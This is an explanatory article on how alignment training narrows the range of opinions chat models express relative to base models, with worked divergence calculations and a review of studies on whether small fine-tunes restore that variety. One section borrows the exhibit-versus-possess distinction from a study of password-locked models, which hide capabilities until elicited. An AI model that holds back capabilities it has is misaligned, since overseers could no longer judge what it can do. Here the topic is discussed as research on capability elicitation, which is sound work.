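# Restoring varied opinions in chat models by cheap fine-tuning, and what it shows about alignment training

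## Base models, chat models and how varied opinion is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of general text, then train it further into a *chat model* that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Chat models tend to express a narrower range of opinions than the base models they came from. If someone asks the same contested question many times, a chat model mostly repeats one of the varied answers that a base model gives.

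Further training can bring some of the variety back. This raises the questions of how little training is enough and, if very little is enough, whether the chat model still held the variety without showing it (*suppression*) or had lost the information and learned it again (*erasure*). Few experiments have tried fine-tuning on only a few hundred opinion examples, so much of the evidence on both questions is indirect.

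### From base model to chat model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In *pretraining*, the first step of training, software calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The software then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to reduce the loss. The average loss is called the *cross-entropy*.

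Training with cross-entropy loss favours a model whose predicted probabilities match the proportions in its training text. Suppose a question turns up many times in that text and 60 percent of the writers answer yes. A model that predicts yes with near certainty does slightly better on those writers but much worse on the other 40 percent, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 60 percent. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that pretraining may push a model towards the spread of opinion among the people who wrote its training text. This description is approximate, since overfitting or hints in the surrounding text can change the model's predictions. People who write on the internet are also not a representative sample of American adults, so a base model can give varied answers that still don't match the spread of opinion in the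 United States.

*Alignment training* covers the later stages. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chat model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. Unlike cross-entropy, an average rating does not reward a model for giving different answers in the right proportions. If one answer earns 0.81 and another 0.80, the model gets the highest average by always giving the first. Sorensen (2025) gives the example of random numbers in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford. The people who rate answers think 7 looks the most random, so chat models almost always pick it. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which reduces the tendency to settle on a single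 answer but does not remove it.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Alignment training is itself a series of fine-tunes. Fine-tunes that aim to restore variety are often much smaller, and many use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to them.

When a model writes, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and researchers can learn almost nothing about the distribution's shape from a single conversation. Some systems instead use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, so a model that leans 54 to 46 gives the same reply as one that leans 99 to 1. To see the range of answers, researchers either sample many of them or read the probabilities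 directly. Reading the probabilities is easy with a multiple-choice question, because researchers can take those of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and so on, ignore all other tokens and rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to one.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) found that base models given only a description and a question put about half of their probability on valid answers. The usual distance measures ignore the other half, so a base model can score as a close match to public opinion even when about half of its sampled responses are not valid answers.

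### One question and three kinds of pluralism

Pew Research Center (2019) surveyed 2,524 US adults in December 2018 about the country's future. One item asked what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education, for the sake of future generations. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, prints the item as it stands in OpinionQA, a collection of Pew questions that researchers use to test language models:

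- a top priority: 53.8 percent
- an important, but not a top priority: 34.0 percent
- a lower priority: 8.2 percent
- should not be done: 3.9 percent

The shares add up to 99.9% because of rounding, so the calculations below rescale them to 100%. Pew's chart merges the last two options and shows 54%, 33% and 13%. The survey's margin of error is 2.5 points, so the decimals aren't reliable.

What would it mean for a model to answer this question pluralistically? Sorensen, Moore and their co-authors separate three senses.

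*Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. Sampled a thousand times, such a model would call education spending a top priority about 538 times and oppose the increase about 39 times. The property depends on the population chosen, so the same model could match Americans but not Japanese respondents.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable views in one reply, and is named after the "Overton window" of views that a public finds acceptable. Here the model might write that many people would put education first, that others think it important but would place health care or the national debt ahead of it, and that a smaller group would spend no more. A model that gave this same answer every time could still be fully pluralistic in this sense. Sorensen expects alignment training to improve Overton pluralism,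 to the extent that people prefer balanced replies. The narrowing discussed below is a loss of pluralism in the distributional sense.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can take up a perspective when a prompt asks for it. Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* reports that 66 percent of Democrats but 36 percent of Republicans call education spending a top priority. A steerable model should therefore call it a top priority more often when the prompt names Democrats than when it names Republicans. How much more often is less clear, because members of each party disagree among themselves, but the natural target is the distribution of answers within the named party.

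Matching a population's opinions is not always a good aim. A distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and a firm that runs a customer-service assistant wants the same answer each time. But distributional pluralism can be measured numerically, which makes it the most convenient of the three properties for studying what training has changed.

### Knowing the spread and answering with it

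A chat model may estimate fairly accurately what share of Americans would call education spending a top priority, yet choose the same option nearly every time it is asked the survey question itself. Saying that the model "knows" the spread of opinion means here only that it can write out the percentages.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, asking for a string of 30 simulated answers, and asking for percentages. In their simplest test, the prompt described a biased coin and stated its probability of heads. The token probabilities were still far from the stated value, while the written percentages and the strings of 30 flips were much closer.

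The same happened with opinions. The researchers asked models to answer as particular groups (Democrats, women, residents of a given country) and measured the *total variation distance* from the real answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. GPT-4 scored 0.229 with written percentages, 0.278 with strings and 0.550 with token probabilities. Giving every option equal weight scores 0.363, so GPT-4's token probabilities were further from the real answers than equal weights would be. The string method is at a disadvantage because even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

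More recent models show the split too. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, call the token probabilities a model's behavior distribution and the written percentages its knowledge distribution. They prompted three open models of 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer as people from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the two distributions differed even in their most likely answer.

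If a chat model can state that a third of the public holds some view but almost never gives that view in its own answers, the information is still in its weights, and a small fine-tune might only need to connect that information to the answers. This is weak evidence that alignment training suppresses varied opinions rather than erasing them, because the model may have learned published survey results as facts, and reciting them is a different ability from producing varied opinions. A study of restored variety should therefore measure the model's answers rather than its written estimates of public opinion.

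### The education question in numbers

An invented chat model puts 97 percent probability on "a top priority" and 1 percent on each of the other options. Its most likely answer is also the public's favorite, so it would get a perfect score on a test that checked only the most likely answer. Three quantities show what is wrong with it. All logarithms are to base 2, so the results are in bits.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and its maximum with four options is 2 bits. The public's answers have an entropy of 1.49 bits, compared with 0.24 bits for the chat model's.

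The *excess loss* measures how much worse the chat model predicts the public's answers than the best possible predictor would. A predictor's loss on each respondent's answer is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that answer.

| Answer | Public | Chat model | Cost to the best predictor (bits) | Cost to the chat model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Important, not top | 34.0% | 1% | 1.55 | 6.64 |
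| A lower priority | 8.2% | 1% | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% | 4.68 | 6.64 |
| Average over the public | | | 1.49 | 3.09 |

Even a predictor that matches the public's distribution exactly has an average loss of 1.49 bits per answer, the entropy of that distribution, because individual answers remain uncertain. The chat model's average loss is 3.09 bits. The difference of 1.60 bits is its excess loss, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. Nearly all of the chat model's loss comes from the 46 percent of people who did not choose the first option. Fine-tuning on survey answers can reduce the excess, bringing the average loss down towards 1.49 bits but no lower.

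Excess loss has no upper limit. If the chat model's three small probabilities fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent each, excess loss would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 bits, although anyone who sampled the model would barely notice the change. Many papers therefore use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is zero for identical distributions and cannot exceed 1 in base 2. The average of the public and the chat model is 75.4, 17.5, 4.6 and 2.5 percent, with an entropy of 1.08 bits. Subtracting the mean of the two separate entropies, (1.49 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.87, gives a divergence of 0.22. Lowering the three small probabilities to 0.1 percent raises it only to 0.27.

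Varied answers and a modest divergence don't prove that a model represents public opinion accurately. If a model reversed the public's shares, so that 53.8 percent opposed the spending and 3.9 percent put it first, its entropy would still be exactly 1.49 bits, but its divergence would be 0.49, more than twice that of the collapsed chat model. A model that chose among the four options at random would score 0.14, better than the chat model, despite using no information about Americans. Liu and colleagues found this effect in real data. Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 countries and regions, to the percentages one model wrote without reference to any country, because Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly. Fine-tuning that only flattens a chat model's answers will therefore look like a partial recovery.

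The papers use different measures, so comparing their numbers takes some care. Sorensen and colleagues report Jensen-Shannon divergence in *Spectrum Tuning*, while *Position* reports its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. For the education question, the divergence is 0.22 (0.15 with natural logarithms) and the distance is 0.47. Meister and colleagues use total variation, which is 0.43 for the same question. Jo uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are on the scale. By that measure, the chat model is 0.56 of a step from the public.

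### How much of the gap a fine-tune recovers

To ask how far a fine-tune restores a chat model, one needs a scale with the chat model at one end and the base model at the other. Let D be a model's distance from the target distribution, usually averaged over many questions. Then

gap recovered = (D_chat − D_tuned) / (D_chat − D_base)

The score is 0 percent if fine-tuning doesn't change the chat model's answers, and 100 percent if it brings them as close to the public's answers as the base model's are.

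The score can exceed 100 percent. Averaged over three model families and seven datasets, Sorensen and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.228 for chat models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 after their own fine-tune, whether it started from the base or the chat weights. The fine-tune therefore closed (0.228 − 0.069) / (0.228 − 0.083), or 110 percent, of the gap between chat and base models. This is possible because the base model's answers also differ from people's, so training on human answers can bring a model closer to them than the base model was. A score above 100 percent means that the fine-tune did more than return the model to its earlier state, either by supplying something the base model lacked or by drawing out more than the base model shows when prompted.

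The ratio is also unreliable when the base model is no better than the chat model. In one of the 21 comparisons behind those averages, a task about random draws from an urn, Llama-3.1-8B's chat version has a divergence of 0.086 and its base version 0.124. Fine-tuning lowered the divergence to 0.032, a clear improvement, but the ratio comes out at minus 142 percent.

The choice of distance also changes the result, even when the rest of the measurement is sound. Suppose the divergence is 0.22 for the chat model, 0.04 for the base model and 0.10 after a fine-tune. The fine-tune has then recovered 67 percent of the gap. Taking square roots first, as *Position* does, gives 57 percent for the same three models. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect either percentage, because it cancels out.

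## How alignment training narrows the opinions a model expresses

Most direct comparisons find that a chat model's answers differ more from people's answers than its base model's do, though how much more varies widely between model families. There is also a serious argument that much of the lost variety consisted of poor answers, and that some of the rest now appears within single, longer replies.

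### The first measurements

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the dataset that contains the education question. It has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers asked these questions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five further trained on human feedback.

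The score for each question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, and N is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1. A poor match can still score high, so differences of a few hundredths matter. For example, the invented chat model that puts 97 percent on one answer to the education question would score 0.81.

OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for similarity to the opinions of political moderates, while text-davinci-003, a feedback-tuned model, scored 0.705. The score fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative respondents and from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal ones. The smaller fall among liberals fits Santurkar and colleagues' conclusion that feedback training shifted models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. But scores fell for all five groups on the political scale, and a simple change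 of side would normally have raised at least one of them. Narrowing explains the overall fall better, because the tuned model tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its approval rate for Joe Biden was above 99 percent.

AI21's models changed much less. From the base model j1-grande to its feedback-tuned successor, the score against very liberal respondents went from 0.780 to 0.782, and the score against very conservative ones went from 0.805 to 0.778. The companies disclosed little about their training, and j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning, so these pairs are not clean before-and-after comparisons.

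Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from cross-national surveys. According to Sorensen and colleagues in *Position*, the models put most of their probability on a few options, whereas people's answers were spread out. But all of those models had already been through alignment training, so the study could not show that the training caused this concentration.

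Sorensen and colleagues therefore compared base and chat models on 741 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions. Base models don't reliably reply with a letter, so they began each prompt with answered example questions. They chose the example answers at random and averaged the results over five prompts. The Jensen-Shannon distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 for the base LLaMA2-13B to 0.53 for the chat version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma-7B. By the same measure, Japanese respondents are 0.26 from Americans, half the distance of Gemma's chat model.

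The amount of narrowing depended on the training recipe. Different teams made the assistants Alpaca and Tulu from the same LLaMA base model. The base model's answers were at a distance of 0.38 from American answers, Alpaca's at 0.41 and Tulu's at 0.52.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the exception. Its distance from American answers barely changed (0.40 to 0.42), and on a personality questionnaire the chat model was closer to people than the base model was (0.44 against 0.60). The researchers advise caution about these results because they could not confirm that OpenAI had made the chat model from the "base" model it sold.

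### Three newer model families

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a description of the setting and a question, with no worked examples, and compared its probabilities for the valid answers with a target distribution. The figures below are Jensen-Shannon divergences, so they aren't comparable with the distances above. The last row gives unweighted means over the seven tasks.

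| Task (number of options) | Gemma base | Gemma chat | Qwen base | Qwen chat | Llama base | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (up to 6) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Habermas, opinions of UK residents (7) | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.155 | 0.242 |
| Personality inventory (6) | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.093 | 0.405 | 0.087 | 0.131 |
| New York Times books (4) | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.061 | 0.247 |
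| Rotten Tomatoes films (2) | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| Number game, a reasoning task (2) | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Draws from an urn (up to 6) | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Mean | 0.083 | 0.263 | 0.075 | 0.273 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

The chat model is further from the target in 20 of the 21 pairs, all except Llama on the urn task. On GlobalOpinionQA's survey questions, Gemma's divergence nearly triples, from 0.094 to 0.270, which is worse than the invented chat model's 0.22.

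The narrowing also occurs outside opinion questions. In the urn task, the prompt lists the contents of an urn (say 1 red, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow balls), and the model has to name the color of a ball drawn at random. The model needs no knowledge of any population, and no color is controversial, yet Gemma's divergence rises from 0.071 to 0.185 and Qwen's from 0.059 to 0.198. This looks more like a general sharpening of the model's probabilities than the removal of particular views. Sorensen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the loss to low-entropy distributions.

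Llama's mean divergence rises by only 0.06, compared with 0.18 for Gemma and 0.20 for Qwen. The three base models are about equally good, so the difference comes from the training that followed. The experiment doesn't show which part of Meta's training led to the smaller rise. *Spectrum Tuning* suggests two possible causes of spikiness in general, which are the pull of reinforcement learning towards a single answer and the heavy use of tasks with one right answer in later training. Measuring each model after every training stage would help separate the two.

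Restoration is also harder to measure when a chat model has lost little variety of opinion. On GlobalOpinionQA, the gap in divergence between the base and chat models is 0.176 for Gemma and 0.055 for Llama. An error of 0.01 in a fine-tuned model's divergence shifts the gap-recovered score by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 18 for Llama.

All three models are small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Many developers of closed models restrict access to the base versions, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on those models.

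### Good guesses with bad probabilities

Another set of tests in *Spectrum Tuning* helps show whether a chat model has lost information about what people think or only expresses too much confidence in its best guess. The researchers gave a model up to 21 of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict that person's next answer.

Gemma's chat model predicted people's answers almost as accurately as its base model (40.4 percent versus 42.1 percent), but its loss was much higher, at 4.10 compared with 1.50. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the person's real answer fell from about 22 percent in the base model to under 2 percent in the chat model. When the chat model was wrong, it had given almost no probability to the options it didn't pick.

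Calibration figures confirm this. A forecaster is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 70 percent confidence come true 70 percent of the time. *Expected calibration error* sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. On the World Values Survey task, it rose from 0.015 for Gemma's base model to 0.223 for its chat model, an average difference of about 22 percentage points. For Qwen, it rose from 0.020 to 0.191. Both families' chat models were worse calibrated than their base models on all five datasets that Sorensen and colleagues tried. Llama again differed. Its error on the survey task rose only from 0.012 to 0.024, and its chat model was better calibrated than its base model on the other four datasets.

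Chat models also respond less to examples. *In-context steerability* is a model's ability to shift its probabilities in response to new information in the prompt, such as a dozen earlier answers from an unusual respondent. Across 76 pairings of a model family with a task, the chat model was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35, about equal in 33 and more accurate in 7 (one pairing is unaccounted for). In two of those 7, the task was to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what alignment training teaches.

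When measured by loss rather than accuracy, Gemma's and Qwen's chat models did worse in all 50 comparisons. Llama's did worse in 11, tied in 11 and did better in 3. An unsuitable prompt probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers tried each chat model with the base model's format and two chat formats, and kept the best result.

The same procedure gave different results on eight general benchmarks with right answers, where the chat models were more accurate in 8 of 24 cases, level in 13 and less accurate in 2. They could still use examples in general, but they were bad at letting examples override a strong initial expectation when several answers were possible, which is the skill needed to imitate a respondent with uncommon views.

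### Variation within and between simulated people

A model could match a survey's percentages and still misrepresent the people surveyed. If everyone in a population answered the education question by rolling the same weighted die, the totals could match the real public's, but nobody would hold an opinion, and many people would change their answers in a second round of interviews.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measured whether the individuals a model simulates differ more from one another than each one's repeated answers do. One task asks which color a person most associates with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Human participants had chosen from 88 color chips, twice for each word. Each model simulated 150 people and named a color twice for each of 199 words.

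This gives, for every word, the perceptual distance between a person's own two choices and the average distance between different people's choices. The diversity score is the absolute difference between these distances, divided by √2 and averaged over people. If someone's two colors for "chalk" are 10 units apart and different people's colors are 30 apart, that person contributes 20/√2, or 14.1. In the die-rolling population, the two distances would be about equal and the score close to zero, while humans average 15.82.

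The other task asks for comparisons, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then uses the answers to estimate the probability that the population has more than one concept of a word. For people, that probability is 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians, the part of the study closest to political opinion.

To make the simulated people differ, Murthy and colleagues gave the model personas with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation, put unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question, and raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random. None of the ten models reached human diversity. Noise alone helps little on the color measure, because it increases disagreement between each simulated person's two answers about as much as it increases disagreement between different simulated people.

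The models with preference training generally varied less than their counterparts without it. The study compared five pairs of models, all with 7 billion parameters. Only one pair, Llama 2 and its chat version, compares a base model with a chat model. In the other four, both models had already learned to follow instructions, and one model in each pair had also been trained on preferences, mostly supplied by another AI system. The study is therefore better evidence about the last stage of alignment training than about the whole process, and it suggests that this stage narrows models further. It is only indirect evidence about opinions, because two of its three kinds of material (colors and animals) have nothing to do with contested questions.

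### Several views in one longer answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) accept that chat models give more uniform answers but dispute that much of value is lost. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from internet forums, sampling five answers to each question.

On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, so the chat model's answers were less varied. But they were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5 compared with 2.21.

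They then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer's content the chat answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained material that was also in the chat answer. On this reading, alignment training filters out bad answers and combines the good ones into a single reply.

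The models' positions changed in the same direction. The base model usually answered a controversial question with either yes or no, and rarely presented both sides. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers were more consistent from one sample to the next. Lake and colleagues describe this as a loss of distributional pluralism and a gain in Overton pluralism.

The argument is convincing when a reader wants to learn the main positions from one reply, but less so when the reader wants to know how common each position is. A reply that sets out two sides can read the same whether the public splits 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

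Their own figures also suggest that answers can improve without losing so much variety. They included a third system, the same base model with a fixed prompt containing worked examples of how an assistant replies. On the controversial questions, the prompt raised helpfulness from 2.21 to 4.00, about 70 percent of the chat model's gain, but raised overlap only from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the chat model's rise. On the forum questions, it achieved a similar share of the gain in helpfulness with a little over half of the rise in overlap. The comparison is rough, because the prompted answers were about half as long as the chat model's, but it suggests that quality control doesn't explain all of the narrowing.

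In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues gave base models examples and hints. The base models then wrote answers about as similar to a chat model's answers as the chat model's answers were to each other. The researchers take this as support for the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, the view that a model learns its abilities in pretraining and that alignment training mainly selects among them. The result shows that a base model can already behave like a chat model. The experiment doesn't test whether a chat model can still produce the base model's range of answers, which restoring variety requires.

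### Where one answer cannot gather several

A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter can't present two sides. The closest it can come is to choose a noncommittal option, which some survey questions offer. For example, a GlobalOpinionQA question on the morality of divorce includes "depends on the situation". Such hedging may explain some of the lost spread in answers, but it can't explain near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden, or the rise in divergence on the Rotten Tomatoes and number game tasks, which have only two options.

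Quality control doesn't explain the narrowing any better. The scoring counts only the listed options, so the base model's rambling is excluded before the comparison. In the urn task, every color is an acceptable answer as long as it comes up at the right rate.

The multiple-choice format may still exaggerate how much narrowing a user would notice. It measures the probabilities a chat model gives to the letters A to D, but the model rarely has to pick a letter in ordinary conversation. There, it would probably answer the education question with a few balanced sentences. The narrowing matters most when people use a model in place of survey respondents or to produce many separate answers.

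Sorensen and colleagues tested that last use with 22 tasks that have many correct answers, such as naming a US state, a car brand or a prime number. They drew 100 answers from each model and counted the different valid ones. With three examples in the prompt, base models averaged 37.2 and chat models 21.5. When the prompt also described the task, the averages were 44.2 and 20.7. Filtering out poor answers doesn't explain the difference, because the count already excludes them, and neither does gathering several answers into one, because a reply that names one state cannot summarize the others.

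The order reverses when models are given only the description, without examples. Chat models then produced 11.7 different valid answers and base models 5.8, because fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid. The chat models also varied widely by family, with about 24 different answers from Llama and only 5 or 6 each from Gemma and Qwen. A base model's variety is therefore of little practical use unless the prompt includes a few examples of the kind of answer wanted.

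Human annotators found a similar pattern for Gemma on two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. The base model saw four example exchanges before each prompt, and an answer counted as valid if at least three of four annotators accepted it. The base model gave fewer valid answers than the chat model, but more distinct valid answers. The aggregation argument still partly applies to these prompts, because two long replies that each cover the same three views would count as duplicates.

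## Suppression, erasure and the argument from cheap restoration

If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples brings back a chat model's varied answers, the variety may have been in the model all along. Whether this follows from the result depends on what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show, and on how easily the same examples could have taught the variety to a model that lacked it.

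### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could look the words up.

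For the education question, "answer as a randomly chosen American adult" would be a reasonable prompt, but one that listed Pew's percentages would give the model the answer. Worked examples fall somewhere in between. Meister and colleagues found that these examples brought every model except GPT-3.5 closer to the opinions of the group it was imitating, but they can convey information about the group as well as show what kind of answer to give.

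Nobody can try every prompt, so it is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The definition also excludes abilities that no prompt brings out but light fine-tuning does, and the debate about restored variety is largely about those. *Suppression* therefore has to cover every case in which ordinary prompts don't bring out an ability but the information behind it is still in the weights. *Erasure* covers only the cases in which that information is gone.

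A model can have an ability without showing it, even when nobody has trained it to hide anything. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. For part of training, the plain request failed, but the researchers could get small blue circles by altering the model's internal representations. These were toy models of simple shapes, so the result shows that hidden abilities can exist, but not how common they are in chat models.

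### Three states behind the same answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide a hard case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They put 100 OpinionQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, each under 100 personas with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance between the pooled answers and the public's was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model directly for the public's percentages. In a repeat test, 57 percent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times. The pooled error is a fault, but the repetition alone is not, because real people also repeat their answers.

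At least three states of the weights could lie behind this gap between what a model can state and how it answers.

Alignment training may have left the old distribution intact and added a second way of answering, which some feature of the prompt selects. The obvious candidate is the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that these templates significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in chat models' text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compares fourteen models' metaphors for time with and without the template. Most outputs with the template described time as a river or a weaver, while those without it also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

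Metaphors aren't opinions, though. The switch also doesn't explain everything, because Sorensen and colleagues' chat models mostly did worse even in the base models' format. Another possible switch is the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the reasoning version's answers were 78 percent less diverse in meaning than the base model's. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning did not restore the diversity at any stage.

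A second possibility is that the knowledge is intact but training has reweighted the output probabilities. Changing the prompt format would then do little, because training has changed how the model turns knowledge into answers. Jang and colleagues tested this step by asking open models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. They kept the prompt fixed and added varying fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the stated targets rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with 100 percent and 0.519 with 125 percent. A smooth rise fits reweighting, although gradual damage could look the same. The gap between Qwen's base and tuned versions was 0.26 in this test and 0.34 in the main comparison. If the prompt was the only other thing that changed, most of the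 collapse comes from the weights and a smaller part from the format.

The simplest reweighting is a uniform sharpening, which loses no information. If the public's four shares on the education question are raised to the power 7.55 and rescaled, the top answer gets 97 percent, the next 3 percent and the others less than one in a million. Sampling at a temperature of 7.55 would return the original shares exactly. But in the invented chat model with 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the last three options are tied, so no temperature can separate out the one that a third of the public chose. If that information survives, it is outside the answer probabilities. Sharpening can also be too strong for users to undo. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's two leading options differed by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Recovering a 70 to 30 split from such a gap requires a temperature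 near 17, but OpenAI's interface stops at 2.

Finally, the model may have lost the knowledge that produced its varied opinions but kept published poll results as facts. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulating respondents from estimating how they answered, and finds chat models very good at estimating. Its Pew data on economic opinion date from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so the models may have been trained on reports of the results. A model that kept only the poll results would do badly on questions that no pollster has published.

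This last state complicates any restoration experiment, because a small fine-tune could teach the model to turn its remembered percentages into answers. That would bring back its variety without the base model's way of producing it. The link between percentages and answers may be very simple. Liu and colleagues combine a model's written percentages with its own favorite answer using a formula with a single adjustable setting. Whether the variety was "suppressed" then depends on which ability is meant, since the weights held the information about the public but not the capacity to answer as its members do.

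### The argument and its weak points

The argument from cheap restoration runs as follows:

1. The base model gave a spread of answers.
2. The chat model made from it does not.
3. A small fine-tune brings the spread back.
4. The fine-tune was too small to have taught the spread.
5. So the chat model held the spread all along.

The base model's spread of answers may never have been an ability. A model that cannot predict which answer letter comes next also divides its probability among all of them. Jang and colleagues found that base models were poor at deliberate sampling too, with all three missing both of the uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. The best evidence against this doubt would be variation that uncertainty alone would not produce. *Emulate or Estimate?* reports that base models recover some of the demographic structure of economic opinion, whereas a model that was merely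 uncertain would give every group the same evenly spread answers. However, economic opinion is strongly partisan, so the result may not carry over to less political subjects.

The second premise is ambiguous. If "does not" means that the chat model no longer holds the spread, the premise contradicts the conclusion, so it must mean that the spread doesn't show under the prompts and measures tried so far. Different measures can also give different results. On PRISM, the answers of Karouzos and colleagues' reasoning model had become much more alike in meaning, yet a classifier of logical relations still rated them as contradicting one another on balance. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected real differences of stance or incoherence. A defender of the argument can reply by trying many formats and more than one measure. If one of the formats restores the spread, the fine-tune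 is unnecessary, because the model has the ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

The variety that returns after a fine-tune may also differ from the variety that was lost. Olmo 3's developers trained its non-reasoning assistant from the collapsed reasoning model, and Karouzos and colleagues found that this step recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. But it used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three versions of GPT, so the variety may be new. With a small fine-tune on opinions, researchers can check by comparing the tuned model with its base model on questions absent from the training data. Training on real survey answers would tend to correct the base model's mistakes about the public, so if those mistakes return along with the variety, the model has probably recovered some of what was lost.

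The fourth premise is the weakest, because survey results contain so little information. One hundred whole percentage points can be divided among four options in 176,851 ways, so one question's result takes at most 17.4 bits to specify, and the results of 300 questions fit in about 650 bytes. Fine-tuning on 300 such results could teach the model all of them. It can't have supplied the percentages for new questions, but it could have taught a general rule, such as giving the favorite option about half the time and sharing out the rest. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that even one example can settle many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. The reply is that a general rule can't determine which minority view is popular on an unfamiliar question. If the tuned model gets that right, the information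 came from its earlier training.

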